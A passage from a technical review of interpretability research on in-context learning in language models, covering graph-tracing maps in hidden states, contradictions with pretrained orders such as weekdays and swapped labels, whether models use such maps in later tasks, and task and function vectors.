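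Averaging a word's states over many occurrences largely evens out the influence of the previous word, because each neighbour comes just before the word about equally often. The averages would therefore still form a map, but individual states would keep a trace of the previous word however long the context became. In Yang and colleagues' first theorem, by contrast, all states of a word approach the same vector. Arditi found clear traces of the previous word in the last 200 states of 1,400-token walks, so the theory seems to fit the averages that researchers plot better than it fits the individual states that the model uses.

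### Whether the model minimizes energy

Park and colleagues propose that the model runs an internal energy minimization process, and they connect this with accounts of in-context learning as gradient descent inside the model. Their formal hypothesis is the weaker one that energy falls as the context grows, which could happen without any process that works to lower it.

On the ring, the two ideas are mathematically almost the same. Gradient descent on the energy changes a pattern by a small step in the direction that lowers the energy fastest:

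x ← x − ηLx

With a step size η of 1/4, each node ends up with half its own value plus half the average of its neighbours. This is one round of averaging from the ring example, divided by two. The states of a model that averages will therefore look as if an optimizer were updating them, even though no part of the model calculates the energy or compares arrangements.

On present evidence, "energy minimization" describes what averaging does to the states rather than a separate algorithm. Averaging needs only attention heads of known kinds, while nobody has found a mechanism in the model that evaluates arrangements of the states. The energy stays above zero, but this doesn't distinguish averaging from a separate minimizer, because a minimizer that had to keep the words apart, as in Park and colleagues' theorem, would also stop above zero.

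Researchers could test this by redirecting the attention in a few middle layers from neighbours to random words. If the model is averaging, the map would become less clear, and later layers would improve it only at their usual rate. If it is searching for a low-energy arrangement, later layers should do more to make up for the damage. Arditi's ablation, a rough version of this test, switched off the top 32 previous-token heads. The other heads did not rebuild the grid by layer 26, which fits averaging better than a search.

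## What happens when the context contradicts pretrained meanings

Most of the words in the graph-tracing prompts had no strong order of their own, so the graph conflicted with little that the model had learned in pretraining. But training texts constantly repeat the days of the week in order, and a prompt that puts Thursday next to Monday contradicts that order.

When the context contradicts an order learned in pretraining, a model could respond in three ways. The new order could replace the old one in the hidden states. The states could hold both orders at once. Or they could keep the old order while a late step, such as copying from the prompt, changes only the answer. The answer can be the same in all three cases, so researchers have to look at several places inside the model to distinguish them.

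### A week in the wrong order

Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that this circle, in Llama-3.1-8B and two older models, consists of seven separate clusters with almost nothing between them. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In text from web pages, the preceding words shifted all seven days together but didn't rotate them around the circle. Ordinary context therefore doesn't change the order of the days.

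Park and colleagues shuffled the names of the seven days of the week, placed them on a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from that ring. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days in a circle in calendar order, so lines joining the new neighbours formed a star. The third and fourth components showed the new ring. As the context grew, the Dirichlet energy fell along these two components but not along the first two.

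At first the model predicted calendar neighbours. This tendency dropped quickly after a few pairs, then faded slowly as the model began to predict neighbours on the new ring. With enough context, the model predicted these new neighbours well, even though the calendar still dominated its hidden states.

The picture of the new ring is weaker evidence than it seems that the model holds both orders, because the ring could be left over from pretraining. Seven points on the calendar circle allow only three pairs of wave patterns, with one, two or three waves per week. Suppose the new ring joins each day to the days three before and three after it, so that Monday's neighbours are Thursday and Friday. The pattern with two waves per week gives Monday a value of 1, Thursday and Friday 0.62, and Tuesday −0.22. Plotted together, this pattern and its shifted copy form exactly the new ring. If they are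 the second-largest part of the ordinary weekday states, the third and fourth components would show that ring before the model read any pairs. The falling energy is better evidence, because a leftover from pretraining would appear without any context.

Neighbour mixing, in which each word's state takes on a little of its neighbours' states, could also produce both rings. On the same star-shaped ring, adding half of the neighbours' average to each day multiplies the size of the calendar circle by 0.55 and that of the new ring by 1.31. The calendar circle would still fill the first two components if it started out more than 2.4 times as large as the new ring. This would explain why "apple" and "sand" moved readily into a grid while the calendar circle remained dominant for the days, without any special mechanism for preserving old meanings. Park and colleagues did not test moving a day along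 either pair of components, so it is unknown which ring, if any, the model's predictions depend on.

### A new order stated as a rule

In *Context Is King* (July 2026), Elad David and Max Fomin of the company Zenity reported the opposite result. Their prompts contained no examples. David and Fomin redefined the calendar by listing the days in a new order and stating that the normal order did not apply, then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday.

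David and Fomin did the same with months, clock hours, signs of the zodiac and musical notes. Without a rule, the models' hidden states followed the ordinary cycle strongly for days, months and hours and weakly for the zodiac. Musical notes showed no cycle, since models arrange them in a line by pitch. They also used everyday nouns with no order, such as "river" and "chair". They tested four Gemma 4 models, three Qwen 3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

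For each day, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, over many differently worded questions. They took these states from a layer three quarters of the way up the model. With cᵢ as the average for the day at place i in the new order, after subtracting the mean over all days, they compared two sets of distances:

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Tᵢⱼ = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

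D is the distance between two days in the hidden states, and T is the number of steps between them around a ring of N items. The score is the rank correlation between D and T over all pairs, a measure taken from representational similarity analysis (RSA). Seven days have only three ring distances, while measured distances are almost never equal, so even a perfectly ordered ring would score about 0.94. Scoring the same states against the calendar shows how much of the old order remains. The table gives averages over ten shuffled orders.

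| Model | New order, days | New order, months | Calendar, days | Calendar, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

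In the largest models, the new order almost completely replaces the calendar order at this position. David and Fomin conclude that this replacement requires a capable model, but size explains only part of the pattern. The calendar order disappears for days in the smallest Gemma model, while in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model it remains for days but disappears for months. Llama-3.1-8B scored just 0.08 for the new order of days.

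Several checks support the result. In one test on Gemma 31B, the new order tied with 14 others for the best fit among all 5,040 possible orders of the days. Thirteen of those 14 are the same ring with a different starting day or direction. When the prompt gave the ordinary order instead, the states followed that order with a score of 0.87.

The model also uses the last hidden state to produce its answer, which could create a ring by itself. If a model often answers with a day close to the right one, days that are close in the new order will get similar final states. But the new order still led the calendar order by 0.52 in Gemma 31B and 0.41 in Qwen 27B when the prompt mentioned a day but contained no question about order.

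The rule could change the shape of the representation as well as the order of the days. When David and Fomin described the days as a family tree, with one day as the parent of two others and so on, the two largest models' internal states grouped the days by level in the tree. The same happened with 31 everyday nouns. Relabelling the days on a stored circle could not have produced a tree.

### Patching, and a simpler reading of the ring

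To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state at the day in the question with the state for another day. When the question asked what comes after Monday and they inserted the state for Friday, Gemma 31B answered with the day after Friday. It used whichever order the prompt gave, the new one or the calendar, in all 84 cases for each. Qwen 27B did the same. A random vector of the same length produced the matching answer only at the chance rate of one in seven. The effect was less consistent in the smaller models. For example, Gemma E2B followed the swap in 90% of cases under the new order and never under the calendar.

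David and Fomin take this result as proof that the model uses a map built from the context instead of looking the answer up. The patch rules out a fixed table in the weights, because the same inserted state led to different answers under different rules. But the model could still be looking up the answer in the prompt. The rule lists the days in their new order, so an attention head could find "Friday" in the list and copy the next day, and inserting "Friday" would then change the answer in the same way. David and Fomin also note that they have not shown that the direction in which the ring lies causes the change in the answer.

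The models' mistakes also fit lookup better. Gemma 31B always got a single step right, but its immediate answers averaged only 57% accuracy over one to six steps. It reached 100% when it wrote out each step. On the ordinary calendar, its immediate answers stayed nearly perfect at every distance. The new ring in the states was evidently much less useful to the model than the old one.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, describes an encoding of list position that could produce most of the ring without any map of relations. Zhou gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and asked about one of them. The final hidden state encoded that fact by its place in the list, and the name in the question hardly mattered. Zhou averaged the difference in this state between questions about two places, then added the average once to the hidden state for a question about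 a new list. The answer switched to the fact at the intended place in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. In lists of up to eight facts, the places formed an ordered chain in the hidden states.

If the days in a stated rule have such places too, days next to each other in the list will have similar final states whether or not the model understands the rule. In a ring, though, the last day is also close to the first. *Context Is King* measures this with a closure ratio, which is the distance between the last and first days divided by a typical distance between neighbours. The ratio is about 1 for a closed ring.

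| How the prompt links the last day to the first | Gemma 31B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 2.09 | 1.96 |
| Names both days together, states no relation | 2.19 | 1.84 |
| States the link by position number | 1.47 | 1.85 |
| States the link with the two names side by side | 1.09 | 1.36 |

In Gemma, the stated relation has its own effect, because the ends move closer even when the names of the two days never appear together. In Qwen, stating the relation this way brings the ends no closer than naming the two days without a relation, so the wording seems to matter more than the relation.

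The trees are harder to explain by places in a list, because the prompt never states a noun's level and shuffling the lines of the rule left the scores for level almost unchanged, at 0.83 and 0.82 for Gemma. Shuffling could also settle the question for the ring if the rule stated each link separately, such as "Tuesday is immediately followed by Friday", and the links were in random order. The states would reflect the relations if they still formed the ring, or places in the prompt if they followed the order of the sentences.

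### Where the two results conflict

The weekday experiments differ in more than their results.

| | Shuffled week | *Context Is King* |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the order | Random pairs of neighbours | A stated rule |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Eight models, up to 31 billion weights |
| Hidden states | At the day's own token | At the last token before the answer |
| Measure | Principal components and energy | Rank correlation over all dimensions |
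| Calendar order | Dominates | Near zero in the largest models |

David and Fomin suggest that the stated rule and the choice of which token to measure both contribute to the difference. Their own data better support the choice of token. They tracked the states through the question in Gemma 31B and found that the calendar order was still in place at the day's token. The new order took over only towards the end of the sentence. If they had measured at the day's token, as Park and colleagues did, they too would have reported that the calendar order persists. The model keeps the old order at one position and uses the new one at another within a single prompt, so "replacement" describes only the final state.

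Stated rules also don't always work better than examples. Llama-3.1-8B formed no usable map from a stated rule, but its predictions followed the new ring after it saw enough example pairs.

The measures could also understate agreement. A rank correlation summarizes the whole arrangement in one number, so a weak second ring hardly affects it. A faint trace of the calendar could still be present when the calendar score is near zero, as a counterpart to the fainter new ring that Park and colleagues found in the third and fourth components.

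Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same shuffled week both as a stated rule and as examples, and measuring both positions each time. In graph tracing, the model predicts from the day's own token, so they would need to add "The next day is" after the last day to separate the two positions. If the new order then dominated the final token after examples as well, the form of the instruction would matter little, whereas if the usual calendar order persisted there, stating the rule would make a real difference. Running both versions on Gemma 31B as well as Llama would show how much the result depends on the model.

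### Swapped labels

Swapping the labels in a classification task creates a simpler conflict. For example, the prompt labels every positive film review "negative" and every negative one "positive", and the model must then label a new review. Unlike random labels, swapped labels follow a consistent rule that the model can learn.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on models from OpenAI and Google, with 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the swapped labels would score far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with swapped ones. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The researchers concluded that only large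 models can override what they learned in training.

Fine-tuning mattered as well as size. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions never dropped below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols restored their ability to follow swapped labels on some datasets.

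Results from 2025 on small open models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on up to eight examples and concluded that prompts can't override the meaning of labels at this size. Its main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

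On the film reviews of the SST-2 dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with correct examples and 47.4% with swapped ones. It followed the swap about half the time, so it did not consistently use either the old meaning or the new one. Accuracy on such reviews had dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one example and by more than 40 after eight. Because accuracy was still falling at eight examples, these results are weak evidence of what would happen at 50. The model that Bigelow and colleagues tested did adopt swapped sentiment labels once it had enough examples.

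*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested learned swapped labels on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt. One was Mamba2 with 1.3 billion weights, a state-space model, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running summary of fixed size. So neither small size nor a lack of attention necessarily prevents a model from following swapped labels. None of these tests involved a leading commercial model of 2026.

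### Where the true label goes

A model that gives the swapped label may still represent the true one internally, which the accuracy of its final output can't show. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the true label with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at an earlier layer. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets. Accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer when the examples were correct, but with swapped labels it rose similarly at first, then fell in the later layers.

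In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, average accuracy was 37.4% when the labels in the examples were swapped. It rose to 47.7% when Halawi and colleagues switched off everything after layer 16, and to 47.6% when they switched off only the attention heads in those layers. Switching off only the late feed-forward networks made almost no difference. Some of the late heads attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels, much as induction heads copy the next word. Removing five such heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped examples on average, and barely changed accuracy with correct examples.

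This is the best evidence that a contradicting prompt can change the output while an earlier layer still points to the old answer. But this late change accounts for only part of the effect. With the layers after 16 switched off, GPT-J scored 64.0% with correct examples, so the gap was still 16 points, compared with 28 in the full model. More than half of the gap was therefore present by the middle of the network. The logit lens also detects only information that already points towards an output word, so it would miss a swapped rule that the middle layers encoded in some other form.

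## Whether models can use the learned structure in a second task

GPT-J's middle layers still indicated the true label when the full model gave the swapped one. A model may likewise form a map from a random walk without using it. Asking the model to continue the walk is a poor test of this, because it can do so by copying. Lepori and colleagues instead showed models a walk and then gave them a second task that depended on where the words were on the map.

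### Deployable and inert representations

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. Otherwise, it is inert in that context, even if a probe can read it from the hidden states. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a later question about the same words.

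A model can therefore use a map for one task but not for another. Kowalyshyn and colleagues shifted next-step predictions by patching and steering, so some information about the graph affects how a model continues a walk. The same information might have no effect on how the model answers a later question.

These definitions are about causes, but Lepori and colleagues measured only the models' answers and the arrangement of their hidden states, without changing the states to see the effect. A wrong answer could mean that the map was inert, or that it made the right word more probable but not the most probable.

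### Predicting the next word after a short delay

The first experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (13 billion). The graphs were grids and lines, each with 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbouring words, as in Park and colleagues' ring experiment.

In the prefilled condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, so the model predicted the next word immediately after the walk's last word. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, along with a request for the next word, so a few tokens marking the end of the message and the start of the reply came between the walk and the prediction. An answer was correct if it was any neighbour of the last word in the walk.

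Lepori and colleagues tested 1,000 random placements of the words for each model and graph. In some models the map formed early and later degraded, so the researchers used the context length at which the states matched the graph best. These lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600.

The models reliably predicted a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled to in the instruction condition. The maps were about as good in the instruction condition, if anything slightly better. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens didn't help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models encode the graph but mostly can't use it a few tokens later.

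The gap could also come from copying. In the prefilled condition, the model predicts from the last word, say "apple", and an induction head can match it with earlier occurrences of "apple". In the instruction condition, the model predicts from a marker that never appeared in the walk, so the head has nothing to match until another part of the model retrieves "apple". A model that only copied would therefore show the same drop in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the map alone can't produce the answer after a delay, but it doesn't show that the model used the map when there was no delay.

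### Two steps down

The second experiment, called adaptive world modelling, makes direct copying useless. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow a rule about positions, and the model has to complete a new pair. Suppose the walk runs over this grid:

| apple | car | bird | egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | milk | house | plane |
| opera | box | sun | mango |
| rock | math | code | phone |

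If the rule is "two steps down", the examples might pair "apple" with "opera", "car" with "box" and "sand" with "rock". The prompt doesn't include the rule or the grid. If the next word to pair is "bird", the correct answer is "sun". "Sun" never comes directly after "bird" in the walk, so a model that copied a word that did would wrongly answer "car", "egg" or "house".

Lepori and colleagues also tried a rule of one step down and, on the 25-word grid, a rule of two steps down and one across. The prompts contained ten example pairs, except for the two-step rule on the small grid, where they contained six because only eight pairs fit the rule.

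Guessing works fairly well with a one-step rule because the right word is always a neighbour in the walk. A model that picked a neighbour at random would be right half the time for "apple", which has two neighbours, and a quarter of the time for "milk", which has four. Its average accuracy over all possible questions would be 33.3% on the small grid, 31.2% on the large one, and 53.3% and 52.1% on the lines.

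The four models did poorly overall. On the small grid they reached about 40% with both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the one-step rule, that is only slightly better than picking a random neighbour.

The two-step score is also less impressive than it looks. Each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one of the eight possible pairs. Six examples use 12 words and the question uses a 13th, which leaves three possible answers. A model could score 33% by guessing among the unused words, without any knowledge of the grid.

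Both scores are therefore weak evidence that the models used the map. But a model might fail for other reasons, such as being unable to work out the rule. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a written list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher. Some models scored above 75% on the small grid with both rules, so they could learn the rule from examples when the coordinates were written out.

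Another possible problem is that nothing in the prompt connects the pairs to the walk. For the larger grid, Lepori and colleagues tested a prompt with three rounds, each a walk of 500 steps followed by three example pairs. The words kept the same places on the grid throughout, but accuracy remained low.

### A weaker map in the example pairs

The hidden states offer a partial explanation. Lepori and colleagues compared the normalized Dirichlet energy of the same words in the last part of the walk and in the example pairs. The energy was higher in the pairs, so the hidden states of neighbouring words were farther apart. They take this as a sign that the model doesn't carry the map over to the new task.

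Part of this difference would arise even in a model that used the map. Neighbour mixing draws neighbouring words together during a walk, but in an example pair the word before "bird" is a label or a word from two rows away. Listing the words in random order after the walk, with no second task, would show how much of the loss comes from this change in word order.

The number of remaining layers may also matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map is clearest around layer 26 of 32. Attention at a later position can read layer 26's output only from layer 27 onwards. That would leave the model six layers to find the rule, apply it and turn the result into a word. Lepori and colleagues suggest that interventions that make the structure available to earlier layers could help.

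### Written reasoning as another route

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "sand is below apple" before it answers, that sentence becomes part of its input, and every layer can use it from then on. Writing out the whole grid would turn the task into the easier version with a written map.

Lepori and colleagues tested four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Each prompt contained a walk of 1,500 tokens or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. The Gemini models could write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning, while the GPT-5 models set their own limit.

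Some of these models did much better than the open ones on lines, with both the one-step and the two-step rule, but accuracy collapsed on grids. A line is easier to reconstruct in writing because the pairs form a single list, and the answer is one or two places further along it. The model has to lay out a grid in two dimensions, and one misplaced word can put others in the wrong row.

Both Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt gave the map in writing, so they could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues also asked them to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on each grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions and accepted any that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if the words were in the wrong places. The models did fairly well but not perfectly. Telling models the size of the grid, and that the examples linked one position to another, improved their accuracy on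 the original task but didn't make it perfect. The main difficulty therefore seems to be working out the correct layout from the walk.

Limiting the models' reasoning had mixed effects. Restricting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning, its minimum, often lowered its accuracy on both next-word prediction and the position rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash can answer without reasoning, and in many cases it did better that way, especially when predicting the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash falls back on its hidden states, which may contain a better map than its written reasoning. Nobody outside Google can inspect those states, so the cause could also be something simpler, such as errors in the written steps.

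By the time Lepori and colleagues published these results in July 2026, newer models had replaced all four. The prompts are also artificial, since people rarely describe a place by listing a thousand random steps through it. A model that fails on these prompts might still combine facts well in an ordinary document.

### Demonstrations from other maps

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Kohsei Matsutani and colleagues tested newer models and improved their scores by putting up to 32 solved versions of the two-step task before the real one. Each demonstration had its own walk, example pairs and answer, with the words in new places. The demonstrations couldn't reveal the layout of the final grid, but they could show how the pairs relate to a walk.

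The walks were only 48 to 80 words long and ran over grids of three sizes, a triangular lattice, and a grid whose opposite edges join. Matsutani and colleagues left out any question whose answer came exactly two places before or after the question word in the walk, because a model could copy it from there. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all nine models. It also rose in three Qwen3 models when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the final one.

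Three of the nine are commercial models from 2026: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The prompt told them to reply with one word. Written reasoning was turned off, except for Gemini, where it was set to low. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations. So at least one recent model can do the two-step task well with little or no written reasoning, unlike the open models in the earlier study.

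#### How much of the gain is elimination

The demonstrations may also teach a model to rule out words it has already seen in the example pairs. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of the final walk, which removes all information about neighbours. The Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, scored almost as well as before, so most of their gain came from ruling out words.

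The commercial models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled, so they were using the order of the words. When they answered with one of the three remaining words, they were right much more often than the 33% expected by chance, and this accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations.

Even so, a model could score high on the four-by-four grid without a full map of it. A model that narrowed the answer down to three words and then picked one two steps from the question word, in any direction, would be right about 80% of the time without knowing which way is down. It would have to combine two separate steps of the walk, which is more than copying, but it would need only a list of neighbours, not rows or columns. Questions in which two of the three remaining words are two steps away would test whether a model knows the direction, because it couldn't answer them reliably otherwise.

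#### The same map in different directions

The demonstrations did not make the grid's structure easier to decode from the model's representations. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that placed each word at a point in two dimensions and used the distances between points to predict which words were neighbours. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a neighbouring pair above a non-neighbouring pair, so chance is 0.5. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the score on the four-by-four grid was 0.78 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with 16.

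The demonstrations changed which plane in the hidden states held the map. Overlap between planes ranges from 0 for perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. The planes with no demonstrations and with 16 had an overlap of 0.34 at layer 20 and 0.19 at the last layer. Between 16 and 32 demonstrations, the overlap was above 0.8 at both layers, so the map had almost stopped moving. Matsutani and colleagues propose that the demonstrations move the map into directions that later layers can read.

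*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in models that are still in training. A probe can find any direction that separates two answers, but the model's output layer uses only directions fixed by its weights. If those directions don't match the one the probe finds, the information is available but doesn't affect the answer. In Pythia-1B, an open research model, the output layer from training step 1,000 predicted the next token from step 256's hidden states better than step 256's own output layer did.

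This makes the proposal plausible, but the shift alone is weak evidence for it, because any long text before the walk might shift the map, whether or not it helped with the task. A control with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the shift depends on the demonstrations.

#### Erasing the map

Matsutani and colleagues tested whether the answers depend on the map by removing the probe's plane from the states of the walk's words. They then trained a new probe and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they made changes of the same size along random directions. The table gives the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer on the four-by-four grid. A drop of 0.1 means the answer became about 10% less probable.

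| Model | No demonstrations: map removed | No demonstrations: random directions | 16 demonstrations: map removed | 16 demonstrations: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues compare the harm from removing the map with the harm from removing random directions. Relative to that baseline, removing the map did more harm with 16 demonstrations than with none in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. They conclude that demonstrations make the model rely more on the map, though still only partly.

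Most of this change comes from the control. The harm from random directions fell in all 15 cases, while the harm from removing the map rose in only eight and fell slightly for Qwen3-4B on this grid. Comparing with a control makes sense because demonstrations may make a prediction harder to disturb in general. But the result would be stronger if removing the map had also done more damage in absolute terms.

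Without demonstrations, removing the map did less harm than removing random directions in 14 of the 15 cases, which fits the claim that the map is inert. But the removal was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.70 without demonstrations, so the model could have used what was left.

Matsutani and colleagues found that demonstrations also helped models solve ARC-AGI puzzles, choose actions on web pages and choose legal moves in the board game Othello. These gains are weaker evidence about maps, because the demonstrations also show what form the answer should take. For ARC-AGI, the score was the share of correctly coloured squares, and copying the input grid would score 51% on the first version and 57% on the second.

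### Wrong answers with the right one still readable

Models can also fail to use information they represent when the task doesn't involve a graph. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong value from its prompt. In one condition, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right value in 73.9% of these cases, 37 times the chance level.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tried to correct such errors. Their prompts assigned a task to each of several names, added some distracting words and then asked which task one of the names had. When a probe's prediction differed from the model's answer, they added to the hidden state a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's prediction. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with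 21 for a random vector of the same length. Accuracy over all questions rose from 32% to 75%.

The repair shows that later layers can use the right answer once it is strong enough along a suitable direction. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction, because the target came from the probe. Early in training, the same method corrected almost nothing.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model has discarded the information. Suppose there are two answers, A and B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always answers A, yet anyone who could see the score for B would know the right answer. The information reaches the output but is too weak to change the model's choice.

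They tested for this in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final hidden state and another on the scores of the 25 possible answers. On the fully trained model's errors, the hidden-state decoder did no better than the score decoder. The test was small, with about 20 training examples per answer, but it suggests that studies of the two-step task should report the probability of the right word as well as accuracy. If "sun" became more probable after a real walk than after a shuffled one, the map, or at least the list of neighbours, would be affecting the model's output, even if the model still answered "code".

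### Training models to use what the prompt contains

Lepori and colleagues suspect that models need different training or a different architecture to use such structure reliably. Kapl and colleagues offer one candidate, models with duplicated or repeated layers. In a second version of their test with handwritten characters, the labels stayed the same throughout training, so a model could either memorize them or read them from the examples in the prompt.

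All the models first learned to use the prompt and then gradually lost some of this ability as they memorized the labels. The grown and looped models kept more of it than a standard model with 12 layers, but they were worse at recalling labels that the prompt didn't contain. Looping might also help with the two-step task, because if a map forms during the first pass through the repeated layers, the second pass can start from states that already contain it. Kapl and colleagues tested graph tracing only with next-step prediction, so it is not known whether their models could also answer "two steps down".

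## How examples of ordinary tasks change hidden states

In graph tracing, the prompt supplies everything the model needs to answer. In most other tasks, the examples only show what kind of answer the user wants, and the model has to know the answer from training. For instance, the examples in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" show that the user wants opposites, but not that the opposite of "clean" is "dirty". If the hidden states contain the information that the user wants opposites, researchers should be able to transfer it to a prompt without examples, such as "clean →", and still get "dirty".

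### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that this works for many simple tasks. In one of their examples, the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the answer is "Yellow". They proposed that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples S into a vector θ at the last arrow, and the later layers apply θ to the query x:

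output = f(x; θ(S))

To separate the two stages, they first replaced "Corn" with an unrelated query such as "Plum", so that θ could contain nothing about corn. They ran the model on this prompt and saved the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one. The later layers could still read "Corn" from its own position, but the saved state was their only source of information that the task was to name a colour. A vector that makes a model perform a task in this way is called a task vector.

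Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. The models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples when the vector was inserted, but reached only 10 to 20% without it. The vectors worked best at an intermediate layer.

In a normal run, the last arrow can still attend to the examples in later layers, so the model might not depend on θ. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another.

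| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the first, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the second, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model's output mostly matched the task encoded in the vector, even though the examples in its context showed a different task. The model has evidently mostly identified the task by layer L, and later layers rarely use the examples again.

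### Function vectors

A task vector is a whole hidden state, so it also contains information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last position. They first averaged the last token's state at layer 12 of GPT-J over many antonym prompts, then added this average to the state in prompts without examples. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

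To find the heads, they recorded each head's average output at the last token of antonym prompts. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold", which hides the rule. While the model read a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts:

effect = P("dirty" with the head's output replaced) − P("dirty" without the replacement)

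If the replacement raised the probability of "dirty" from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the head's effect would be 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over many tasks and kept the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest averages. They summed these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts to get the function vector for antonyms, which they then added to the last token's state at layer 9.

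The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples.

| Model | Shuffled answers | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym of x within five tokens in 2.4% of cases without the antonym vector and 52.7% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had almost no effect, so the vector probably triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than adding the answer directly.

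#### Comparison with induction heads

An induction head at the last arrow would find the earlier arrows and copy the words that followed them, "cold" and "small". These are wrong answers for "clean", but they indicate what kind of word comes next. The ten heads in GPT-J also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. However, Todd and colleagues found that some of them don't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens, so the two groups only partly overlap. The function vectors often contained information about which words are possible outputs, but a vector rebuilt from that information alone did not work as well, so something beyond the copied answers must identify the relation between question and answer.

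How the heads compute that relation is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, adding examples would average out what is specific to each one and leave what they have in common.

### Instructions and examples

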